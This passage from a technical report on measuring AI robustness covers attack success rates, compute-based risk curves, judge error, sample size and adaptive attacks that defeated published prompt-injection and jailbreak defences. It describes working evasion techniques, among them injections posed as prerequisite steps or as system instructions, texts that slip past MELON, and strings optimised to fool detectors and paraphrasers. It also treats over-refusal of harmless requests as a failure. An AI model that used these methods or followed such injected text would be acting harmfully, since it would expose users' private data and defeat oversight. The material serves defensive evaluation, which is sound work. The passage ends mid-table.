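An ASR also depends on how hard the tester searched, as an experiment on search engines shows. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked retrievers, models that rank passages by relevance to a query. The attacker takes an irrelevant passage and inserts, deletes or swaps characters and words until the passage ranks first. Anyone can check the ranking to see whether the attack succeeded, without having to judge harm.

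The researchers tested an ordinary retriever and one trained to resist this type of edit. They used beam search with two budgets:

| Search budget | Ordinary retriever | Trained retriever |
|---|---|---|
| 8 versions kept, 8 variants of each, up to 128 steps | 72.16% | 9.28% |
| 16 versions kept, 16 variants of each, up to 512 steps | 99.66% | 78.01% |

The training appears to remove 87% of successful attacks when tested with the small budget, but only 22% with the large one. The larger search tries up to 16 times as many candidates, which is a modest increase for someone with a graphics card and a few hours.

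The training still raised the average number of edits needed from 63 to 263, with failed attacks counted as 512. Attacks generally took more edits, but most remained possible, so a single ASR at either budget would have been misleading. Tamber and colleagues therefore report the number of steps along with the success rate.

However, steps and queries are poor units for comparing different attacks. One step of GCG, the token-by-token search, can require more than a hundred passes through the target model, while one step of a template attack requires a single reply. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic calculations a computer performs. This resembles the "work factor" in cryptography, the amount of computation needed to break a system.

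Processing *L* tokens with a model of *N* parameters takes about 2*NL* FLOPs, and computing gradients takes about twice that. A 250-token reply from an 8-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 4 teraFLOPs, or 4 trillion operations. One GCG step on the same model tries 128 replacement strings and computes a gradient, which takes about 210 teraFLOPs if the text is 100 tokens long. Ehghaghi and colleagues also count the computation used by the judge and by any model that writes attacks.

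The results are then plotted as a risk-compute curve. The horizontal axis shows the average computation spent per harmful request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests for which an attack has succeeded so far. Each extra query allowed extends the curve to the right. An attack stops at its first success, so easy requests use less computation than hard ones.

Two numbers summarise the curve. Compute to 50% risk is the average amount spent when the attack has broken half the requests:

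$$C_{@0.5}=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar{C}(\lambda)\,:\,\hat{R}(\lambda)\ge 0.5\big\}$$

where λ is the number of queries allowed, *C̄*(λ) the average computation spent and *R̂*(λ) the share of requests broken. If the attack never breaks half the requests, the value is infinite. Average efficiency (AE) is the area under the curve divided by the largest average amount spent, and the paper uses it to express how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation. The definition is a little loose, since this formula gives an average risk with no units, while the results are in risk per teraFLOP. It is safer to use AE for ranking than to interpret its exact values.

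The experiments tested three attacks on ten open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The attacks were GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made disguises. Each attack could query the model at most ten times per request. Four of the models were successive training stages of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released every stage. The table gives the ASR on 200 harmful requests after ten queries per request, with the compute to 50% risk (in teraFLOPs) in brackets.

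| Tulu 3 stage | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52) |
| Preference training | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers, made the model much harder to break. The next stage trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones, and the last rewarded it for correct answers, as checked by a program. Both of these later stages made it less resistant to attack, though it remained much more resistant than the base model. The researchers suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers crowded out careful refusals, but they didn't test these explanations. A developer should attack the model after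 every stage of training, because the final version may be weaker than an earlier one.

The ordinary ASR would have shown this reversal too. Counting computation adds more information when comparing attacks. All three attacks succeeded on every request on the base model, but GCG needed 6.4 times as much computation as JailBroken to succeed on half of them. In the study, larger models increased the computation needed for GCG far more than for templates.

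The curves can also cross. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Under PAIR, the ordinary version was more robust at low budgets and the safety-trained one at high budgets. Under GCG, the safety-trained version was less robust at every budget. After ten queries its ASR was 67%, compared with 36% for the ordinary version. A test using one attack at one budget would have missed this variation.

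Ten queries is a very small budget, however. For GCG, "not reached" in the table means only that the attack had not succeeded on half the requests within a fiftieth of its usual number of steps. None of the attacks adapted to a defence. FLOPs also leave out some of the burdens real attackers face, including the time they spend and the risk that a provider closes their account.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, records queries, time and FLOPs for each of its 12 attacks. It also separates the resources used to find an attack from those used to sample harmful replies with it. This matters because someone sending malicious emails may need a lot of resources to find one text that works, but almost none each time they reuse it.

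### Counting what the model still does

A low ASR can come from a model that does very little. For agents, a tester can record two outcomes on each attacked task *i*: *a<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the attack reaches its goal, and *u<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the agent completes the user's task. ASR is the average of *a<sub>i</sub>*, and utility under attack is the average of *u<sub>i</sub>*. Benign utility is the average of *u<sub>i</sub>* over separate runs with no attack. Four simple agents show why a tester needs all three:

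| What the agent does | ASR | Benign utility | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every task | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stops whenever it finds an injection | 0% | High | 0% |
| Ignores the injection and finishes the task | 0% | High | High |
| Follows the injection and finishes the task | 100% | High | High |

The first three agents have the same ASR. Adding benign utility makes the first agent's failure visible, but not the second's. The last agent completes the user's task and leaks the private data in the same run, so ASR and utility under attack can both be 100%. A strict single score would be the share of attacked tasks in which *u<sub>i</sub>* is 1 and *a<sub>i</sub>* is 0.

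For jailbreaks, the corresponding problem is over-refusal, measured as the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Even a very cautious model will usually answer ordinary questions, so testers use harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. *AdversariaLLM* includes two collections of such requests, one with 250 hand-written prompts and one with 1,000 that software generated to provoke false refusals.

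A developer has to measure over-refusal under the same conditions as ASR. *AdversariaLLM* describes a model trained against attacks with one system message (the standing instructions that come before the user's text). The model may be both robust and overcautious with that message, but neither with a different one. A developer who measured ASR with the first message and over-refusal with the second would get two good scores, even though the model does not achieve both with either message.

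### When the judge is wrong

Jailbreak tests usually need a judge to decide whether an answer was harmful, and judges make two kinds of mistake. A false positive counts a harmless answer as a success for the attacker, and a false negative misses a harmful one. If θ is the true ASR, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the rate that the judge will report on average as

$$p=\theta\,q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

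where *q*<sub>1</sub> is the judge's sensitivity, the share of real successes it recognises, and *q*<sub>0</sub> its specificity, the share of failures it recognises.

If the true attack success rate (ASR) is 1% and a judge catches every success but wrongly flags 5% of failures, the measured ASR will be 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05, or nearly 6%. About five in six of the reported successes will be mistakes. False positives matter most when a model is already fairly robust, because almost all attacks then fail and each failure could be wrongly flagged. False negatives matter more at high ASRs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with a 30% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, which overstates any true rate below 75% and understates any rate above it.

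If people label a sample of answers, the tester can estimate *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q*<sub>1</sub> and reverse the formula, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains:

$$\hat{\theta}=\frac{\hat{p}+\hat{q}_0-1}{\hat{q}_0+\hat{q}_1-1}$$

At low ASRs, small errors in the estimated specificity can change the corrected ASR substantially. In the example above, the correct specificity of 95% recovers the true ASR of 1%. If the estimate from the labelled sample had been 96%, the corrected ASR would be 2%, and at 94% it would be slightly below zero. The confidence interval therefore has to include uncertainty about both the judge and the model.

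The correction also fails when the judge rarely recognises a problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. On one set of conversations the judge reported no defects, and no formula can estimate the true rate from that zero; only human labels could provide an estimate. These were ordinary defects rather than attacks, but the same limit applies to an ASR of zero.

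A judge's error rates can also change from one test to the next. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for answers that five kinds of attack drew from four open models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges were on average only slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The HarmBench judge correctly labeled 45% of the answers that direct requests drew from one model and 58% of those from another. Voting among judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong label.

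The four judges would look considerably better on a typical set of answers. People labelled only answers that a separate judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample contained few plain refusals, which are easy to judge. They rated just 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful. But flagged answers determine a reported ASR, so the finding still casts doubt on published scores.

Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. An attack that never worked could then have a reported any-of-20 ASR of 64%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found a strong effect of this kind for best-of-N, which in one comparison had the highest ASR before correction and the lowest afterwards.

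The paper corrects the ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also consider harmful. This removes false positives but cannot restore harmful answers the judge missed. The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. Judges' accuracy rose to 70% when the test was limited to the 41 requests they handled most consistently, but this excluded the kinds of harm that are hardest to recognise.

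Some disagreement is about what counts as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partially successful jailbreaks as successes, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Someone concerned with whether a model could help build a real bomb would count only instructions that work, and would report a lower attack success rate from the same answers.

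### When the sample is small

Even a perfect judge leaves the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of trials. If none of *n* independent trials succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is the value at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

$$\theta_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If all 40 attacks in a test fail, the limit is about 7%, so the developer cannot rule out that one attack in 14 would succeed. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 trials without a successful attack, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

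Small samples also make differences between models hard to detect. If one version fails on 10 of 100 attacks and the next on 5, the improvement is 5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 7, so the second version may be no better. Running the same attacks on both versions and comparing the results case by case usually narrows the margin, because some of the variation comes from differences between the attacks.

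The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Ten attempts in each of four scenarios also make 40 trials, but they cover only four scenarios. If one scenario in ten is vulnerable, there is a 66% chance that none of the four is, and then no number of extra attempts on them would reveal the problem. Adding scenarios usually improves an estimate of how many are vulnerable more than adding attempts per scenario does.

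A larger sample makes the estimate more precise only for the attack that the tester ran. If a poor attack fails three thousand times, the tester has strong evidence that this attack doesn't work, but not that a better one would fail.

### Settings that change the score

Chouldechova and colleagues include the system prompt, sampling temperature and maximum reply length among the conditions that define an attack success rate (ASR). If two tests differ in any of these, the difference between their ASRs may come from the settings rather than the models. Some settings change unnoticed. Many chat models automatically insert the current date into their instructions, so the same test a week later uses slightly different inputs. *AdversariaLLM* therefore stores every input token.

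Software errors can be just as important. GCG searches over tokens, but a person attacking a commercial model can only send text, and some token sequences cannot come from any text. Earlier tools checked the attacker's string alone and missed cases where its first or last characters would merge with the text next to it. In 3,000 GCG runs, the toolbox's stricter check rejected an extra 2% of candidates and affected 94% of the runs. This and other corrections to token handling raised ASR by up to 28% on some models with the same attack, data and model weights, an increase that could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better attack.

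Running several prompts at once can also change the replies. With Llama 3.1 8B, the standard software reproduced the reply from a one-at-a-time run in only 19% of cases, while the toolbox did so in 71%. A tester trying to detect a small effect from a defence has to remove this variation or average it out over enough runs.

The choice of harmful requests also affects the score. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even though some developers never trained their models to refuse it. Such a model scores badly without being any easier to manipulate. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that, for the safety-trained Qwen model, the computation needed to break half the requests varied about fivefold between types of harm, with harassment and cybercrime at the two extremes. Separate scores for each type of harm would show this variation,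 while an overall ASR depends on how many requests of each type the benchmark includes.

### Scores that don't depend on an attack

Because an ASR depends heavily on the attack, some researchers have tried to measure robustness without running one. In *GRE Score*, Li, Chen and Ho (2026) adapt their earlier score for image classifiers to language models. They use a generative model to write a range of test prompts, then measure the margin between refusal scores. A larger margin means the tested model is further from giving an answer it should refuse. They derive a certificate of robustness from these margins.

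The main advantages are speed and consistency. A developer can use the same procedure on every model version without finding the best attack for each, and GRE took one-eighth to one-fifth as long as traditional evaluation. Its ranking of eight well-known models was consistent with an attack-based ranking from TrustLLM, an existing benchmark. *Retention Score* (2024) uses a similar method for models that read both images and text, and scores image attacks and text attacks separately.

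The agreement with TrustLLM is encouraging but limited evidence. Eight models is a small sample, and agreement with a ranking would mean little if that ranking were based on weak attacks. A developer also can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is safe enough to release.

An average margin can also hide the worst case. A model with a comfortable margin on nearly every generated prompt may have none on an unusual prompt that the generator never produced, and an attacker will look for that prompt. A certificate covers only the kinds of change its assumptions allow, whereas a jailbreaker can replace the whole text. GRE is therefore most useful as a quick check between full tests, for example to detect that a new training stage has reduced the margin.

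It is less useful for indirect prompt injection, because a refusal margin measures only how readily a model declines.

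## Why fixed attack sets overstate robustness

The easiest way to measure an attack success rate (ASR) is to run a fixed set of known attacks on the model, such as a published collection of jailbreaks or injections, and report the share that work. The result is often misleading because the developer has usually seen the same attacks, or similar ones, while designing the defence.

Suppose a company trains a filter for its email assistant on a thousand known injections, most of which tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions. The filter can get a near-perfect score by learning to recognise this wording. An attacker who knows about the filter, or who notices that certain emails never work, can phrase the same request as a routine office procedure, which the filter has not learned to stop.

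The score on a fixed attack set, like the score for any known attack, is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. A developer who designs a defence to lower that score makes it a looser bound, unless the defence also works on texts outside the set.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes a defence that stopped one kind of attack but not another. The defence was a paragraph added to the instructions of three commercial models, telling them to distrust later additions to a document that contradict its main part. An attacking model had up to 15 tries in each run. In two scenarios the attacker had to fake authority, for example by forging an update to a paper's review scores, and the paragraph cut its successes from 23 of 90 runs to none. In another scenario the attacker tried to get an earlier user's password, and it succeeded in 18 of 45 runs without the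 paragraph and 18 of 45 with it. A developer who tested only faked authority would have thought the defence was complete.

### Twelve defences and the attacks chosen for them

The broadest test of this problem is *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Nasr and colleagues released in October 2025 and published at USENIX Security 2026. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences whose originally reported ASRs were mostly near zero. For each defence, they chose the attacks they thought most likely to work from four families: gradient search, reinforcement learning, genetic search and the human contest. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

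Three of the defences change only the text around the untrusted text. Spotlighting adds markers that separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks. One successful attack on Prompt Sandwiching presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before the user's task, so repeating the user's request did not discourage the agent from doing it. Against RPO, reinforcement learning reached an ASR of 98% and gradient search reached 96%.

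Three more defences train the model on existing attacks: Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, and StruQ and MetaSecAlign against injections. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached a 100% attack success rate on Circuit Breakers and succeeded in every StruQ case the team tried, mostly by imitating system-level instructions. MetaSecAlign trains a model to prefer responses that follow the user over those that follow an injection. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks, but the genetic search reached 96%.

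Four defences (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate filters that screen text for attacks. The search received each filter's verdict and confidence score, which showed when a rewrite was rated less suspicious. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office notes, so a filter could block them only by also blocking many harmless messages.

The last two defences rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and flags any tool call that appears in both runs, since the user's request can't have caused it. Against MELON on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the search had a 76% success rate without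 information about how the defence worked, and 95% with it. The texts behind the higher rate told the agent to act only if it was working on the user's real request.

The table gives Nasr and colleagues' results on AgentDojo. The static attack is a single standard template that comes with the benchmark.

| Model | Defence | Static ASR | Search ASR | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
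| | Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| | PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| | Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| | Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| | MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 35% | 100% | 57% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| | MetaSecAlign and Spotlighting | 1% | 99% | 68% |
| | MetaSecAlign and Prompt Sandwiching | 4% | 99% | 79% |
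| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| | Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 75% |

Part of the jump from 1% to 99% comes from the search being a better attack than the template. With no defence, Gemini's ASR also rises from 30% to 100%. Comparing the same search with and without a defence gives a better measure of what the defence contributes. By that measure, Spotlighting lowered Gemini's ASR by one percentage point and MetaSecAlign lowered Llama's by four. PIGuard achieved a much larger reduction of 29 points, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear whether the filters would keep any of their resistance once tuned to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

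A static test can also hide a defence's benefit, as it did with GPT-5 Mini. The template never worked on this model, so its success rate was zero with or without Spotlighting. The search succeeded on 75% of tasks against the undefended model and on 47% with Spotlighting. The team predicts that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their results should not be used to rank the defences. They generally tested each defence on the benchmark its developers had used, so the criteria for a successful attack differ. An attack on StruQ succeeds if the model prints a set phrase, while an attack on Circuit Breakers has to produce harmful content. They also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because the attack would fail by design on most of the chosen tasks. Those defences suit only a limited range of tasks, but the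 study gives no reason to think they would fail in the same way as the twelve it tested.

### What people did to the same defences

The human contest covered five of the defences across ten models. Participants together broke every scenario that the genetic search also attempted, while the search broke 69% of them. Participants submitted 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

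A defence can make attacks much harder even if a few still succeed. On the one task used to test the MELON defence, 11.1% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without MELON, and 0.4% worked with it. That reduction would not stop an attacker who can keep trying until something works, but it would help a provider that closes accounts after repeated failures.

The shares of successful submissions are rough, because people could resubmit shorter versions of a text that had already worked. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it, an increase that probably reflects who was submitting and how often.

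### What knowing the defence adds

In an adaptive test, the attacker usually searches harder than in a static one and also takes the defence into account. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, come closer than Nasr's team to separating these two differences. They used 100 injection tasks to test eight defences on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six of the eight on an agent built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The eight defences were two detectors, a filter for improbable text, three changes to the prompt, paraphrasing and fine-tuning on failed attacks.

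The attacker had white-box access to the agent and the defence. To get past a detector, it searched for a string that minimised

$$L_{\text{joint}}=\alpha L_{\text{attack}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{detect}}$$

where *L*<sub>attack</sub> is low when the agent is likely to call the attacker's tool, *L*<sub>detect</sub> is low when the detector is likely to pass the text, and α sets the balance. One detector, a small model trained to recognise injections, flagged 61% of the plain injections. After the search it flagged 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama agent.

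Zhan and colleagues also tested two of the defences with strings they had optimised against the undefended agent. Both columns below therefore show results for attacks found by a serious search, and they differ mainly in whether the search took account of the defence.

| Defence | Agent | ASR, search ignored the defence | ASR, search targeted the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
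| | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 54% |

The filter works against the first kind of string because the search produces easily recognised gibberish. The attacker then switched to a method that builds more natural text one token at a time. Against the paraphrasing defence, the attacker added a second string that made the paraphraser reproduce the attack almost unchanged. In both cases, the attacker knew which property of the text to change because they knew the defence.

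All eight defences ended with an attack success rate (ASR) above 50%. With no defence, plain injections had succeeded on 56% of tasks with the Vicuna agent but only 9% with the Llama agent. The study used small models that are now old, gave the attacker full access, and optimised a separate string for each task. It tested one defence at a time and did not measure how many ordinary tasks the agents could still complete. It is good evidence that these defences can fail, but weak evidence of how often they would in a commercial product.

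### What an attacker learns from repeated tries

The main experiment by Jain and colleagues (ICML 2026) used newer models and an attacker with no access to their internals. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each served as both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, for 945 runs in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the defender's earlier replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender started each round with no memory of the previous ones.

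| Defender | ASR after 1 round | ASR after up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

These figures come from the full paper, which includes an evaluation from July 2026. In the abstract on the conference's website, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%. The ranking of the models is less certain than the rise in ASR, because Opus had a higher ASR than GPT-5.4 (15.2% against 10.8%) under a broader rule for detecting leaked information. ASR was still rising at round 15, the limit the researchers had set to save computation.

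Fifteen tries could raise the attack success rate even if the attacker learned nothing from them. To measure this effect, the researchers ran three of the scenarios with an attacker that could not see its earlier attempts or the replies to them. It succeeded in none of 36 runs, while an attacker that had the same number of tries but could see this history succeeded in 13 of 36. Most of the gain in those scenarios came from seeing the history.

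Jain and colleagues also made a fixed set from the texts of 62 successful runs and replayed each sequence three times on all three models. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they came from, but in only 12% of trials on the other two. Sequences that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those that had worked on Gemini also worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A developer who collects attacks from a weaker model and replays them on a stronger one may therefore see almost nothing succeed, even if the stronger model has other weaknesses. Shi and colleagues found the same problem when testing Gemini 2.5, where attacks saved from the previous version did far worse than the best new searches.

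The benchmark can understate or overstate robustness. In another set of three scenarios, giving the defender a memory of the conversation lowered the attack success rate from 57% to 31%, so the standard set-up favours the attacker. But the result also depends heavily on which model is attacking. Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its runs as attacker and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%, so a tester who used only GPT-5.4 would have reported all three defenders as considerably safer.

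### When a defence hides the search signal

An adaptive attack can also give a falsely reassuring result. Its search needs some sign of progress, which a defence can hide without fixing the weakness. For example, if a filter replaces every suspicious reply with the same refusal, the attacker can't tell which attempts came closer to working, even if some text could get past the filter.

Shi and colleagues may have seen this effect in Gemini 2.0. They tested eight defences with three search methods each, running every search against both the defended model and the undefended one. They then tried the attacks found on the undefended model against the defended one. The direct search did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and search method. In the other eight, the carried-over attacks did better, although the attacker had ignored the defence while making them.

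The team suspects something like gradient obfuscation, which researchers had already seen in image classifiers. A defended classifier's gradients can be too noisy to guide the search, yet the classifier is just as easy to fool with an image made without them. The team did not test this explanation for Gemini. Some of the eight cases may be due to chance, since search results vary between runs. All 24 combinations also came from one scenario, the theft of a passport number through a calendar event.

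A developer can guard against the problem without knowing its cause by running both kinds of attack and reporting the better result:

$$\text{ASR}=\max\big(\text{ASR}_{\text{direct}},\ \text{ASR}_{\text{carried over}}\big)$$

This takes little extra work, because the developer already has the undefended model. The carried-over attacks are only a supplement, though, because their success rates were low in Jain's replay experiment. Searching for longer can also help. Nasr's reinforcement-learning attacker scored almost nothing against the Data Sentinel defence at first, so a tester who had stopped early would have called the defence robust.

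### Whether the attackers are too strong

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and Zhan and colleagues assume one who can read the model's weights. Few real attackers have either, so a developer might reasonably object that a defence doesn't need to withstand attackers this capable.

Nasr's team replies that security testing should measure the defence itself, without assuming that the attacker has limited resources. Breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone has, while a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day only makes the attack more expensive. Their own attacks also used limited resources. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, the median successful attack took 14 queries, and the contest participants only typed into a web page.

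The objection is stronger when applied to feedback. In these tests the attacker could see how the agent responded to each attempt, which the sender of a malicious email normally can't. The sender can still practise on their own account with the same product and send only the text that worked best. But that text has to work in many people's conversations, so a real email attack takes more work than the median of 14 queries for a single task suggests.

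A second test of MetaSecAlign seems to support the objection, though almost everything about it except the model and the type of attack was different from the first. In 2026, He and colleagues used the same kind of genetic search as Nasr's team and got an ASR of 12.5%, far below the 96% that Nasr's team had found.

| | Nasr and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model that MetaSecAlign trained | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
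| Model that wrote the attacks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Attempts per task | Up to 800 | Up to 248 |
| AgentDojo tasks | 80, from three areas | 40, from four areas |
| ASR with no defence | 100% | 17.5% |
| ASR with MetaSecAlign | 96% | 12.5% |

The row for no defence matters most because it shows that the search rarely worked on the 8-billion-parameter model even without MetaSecAlign. A low ASR with MetaSecAlign is therefore weak evidence that the defence works. The fall from 17.5% to 12.5% is only two tasks out of 40, which could easily be chance. In both tests, MetaSecAlign made little measurable difference against this kind of search.

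The small attacker model cannot fully explain the low numbers, because the same attacker broke 70% of the tasks on an undefended 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and 92.5% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The 8-billion-parameter Llama may be hard to hijack partly because it struggles with tasks of any kind. It completed only 40% of the ordinary ones. The choice of tasks may also have affected the results. The 40 tasks are not a random sample, because He and colleagues picked pairs of user task and injection that simpler attacks had already broken on a different small model. They also say that a larger budget might raise the ASR.

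Static and adaptive results differed even with this weaker attacker. On the same 8-billion-parameter model, MetaSecAlign cut the average ASR of five static attacks by 94%, from 13.5% to 0.8%, but cut the ASR of the genetic search by 29%. The static tests used 420 pairs of tasks instead of 40, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but Nasr's team found a gap in the same direction on the larger model.

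Comparing the two tests cannot show how much MetaSecAlign protects against an attacker with modest resources. Measuring that would require running the small attacker on the 70-billion-parameter model, with and without the defence, and recording how the ASR grows with the number of attempts. The defence may have some value, since in Nasr's results it raised the median number of queries before the first success from 14 to 37.

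## Repeating the tests across model versions

Training a model on successful attacks changes the model, so its old attack success rate (ASR) no longer applies. Developers who test continuously therefore repeat a cycle:

1. Attack the current model with a search that adapts to it.
2. Score the attacks on conversations that the search has not used.
3. Add the successful attacks to the training data for the model or its filters, with the right response to each.
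4. Retrain.
5. Search for attacks on the new model from scratch.

Replaying the old attacks in the last step would take almost no effort, but it would have the same weakness as any fixed attack set, because the new model has just trained on those attacks or similar ones.

A new model version needs testing even if its security training hasn't changed. Shi and colleagues have attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024. The models' general abilities improved greatly, but their resistance to injections did not improve as much, and versions that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. A weak model may also resist an injection only because it can't carry out the attacker's task, and a more capable successor would lose that protection.

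### What to keep and what to change

To compare two versions, a developer has to keep the threat model, the test scenarios, the judge, the system prompt and the number of attempts the same. Any outside filters should be on for both versions or off for both. The developer should find new attack texts for each version by running the same search procedure against it separately.

Search procedures improve, though, and a developer who kept using last year's would be testing against last year's attackers. Let *r(M, S)* be the ASR of search *S* on model *M*. If both the model and the search change between releases, the change in the score has two parts:

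$$r(M_2,S_2)-r(M_1,S_1)=\underbrace{\big[r(M_2,S_2)-r(M_1,S_2)\big]}_{\text{new model}}+\underbrace{\big[r(M_1,S_2)-r(M_1,S_1)\big]}_{\text{new search}}$$

Suppose the old model had an attack success rate of 40% under the old search, and the new model has a rate of 35% under a better one. If the better search reaches 80% on the old model, the new model improves on it by 45 percentage points under the same search, although the original results differ by only 5. The developer can find this out only by keeping the old model and running the new search on it too.

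Scenarios also become less useful over time. Once a tool or a type of conversation enters the training data, a test that uses it partly measures what the model has memorised. The developer needs to keep some scenarios out of training and replace any that get in. A test stops being useful when every version scores zero on it, because it can no longer show whether the next version is better or worse.

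### How Google DeepMind tested Gemini

The May 2025 report by Shi and colleagues gives results from before and after one round of training. The models it covers, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, are now old, but the set-up shows how the parts of the cycle work together.

The team attacked the undefended Gemini 2.0 in twelve scenarios, which combine three kinds of private data, two tools (email and calendar) and two formats for the attacker's text (plain text and JSON, a structured data format). The team also tests other tools and goals, such as making payments on the user's behalf, and describes the published results as representative of the larger set of tests.

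Within a scenario, all 2,000 prompts have the same system instructions and user request, such as summarizing the latest email. Only the earlier conversation, up to ten turns long, and its private data vary. An attack succeeds only if Gemini makes the function call, so printing the text of the call doesn't count. In the email scenarios, the message also has to go to the attacker's address, which the team varied so that the search couldn't exploit one particular string.

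The tests cover only the model, without the public product's further safeguards, so the ASRs overstate the risk to an ordinary user. Testing the model alone makes versions easier to compare, because improvements in the product's filters can't be mistaken for improvements in the model. New searches were also affordable. Finding a strong attack text for the undefended Gemini 2.0 cost under $10.

The team kept some material out of training to check whether the model had learned something general. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Training and testing also used different conversations and private data.

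### From attacks to training data

The team built the training data in three steps:

- **Conversations.** It invented a large and varied set of conversations, with many tools, topics and kinds of private data. With a narrow set, the model might have learned something specific to passports and emails.
- **Attacks.** It inserted attack texts that worked. TAP, beam search and the actor-critic attack each produce only a handful of successful texts per run, so the team used those texts as examples for another method, called linear generation. A language model reads a few successful attacks and rewrites them around one of several dozen cover stories. The best results join the pool of examples for the next round. This produced many thousands of texts in varied styles.
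- **Correct responses.** It ran the model again on each successful attack, this time with a warning after the untrusted text not to expose private data. It kept the responses in which the attack failed. A classifier that sees only the user's request and the model's response then helped to remove any that still followed the attacker. The remaining responses complete the user's task, for example by summarising the email.

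The correct responses come from the model itself, so they are close to what it would normally write, and training on them is less likely to damage its other abilities. The team fine-tuned Gemini on the finished examples and also used reinforcement learning, which doesn't need prepared responses.

### What changed between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5

The team then ran its searches against Gemini 2.5. It published a comparison for two of the twelve scenarios, both of which involved a passport number and plain text.

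| Tool | Search | ASR on Gemini 2.0 | ASR on Gemini 2.5 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
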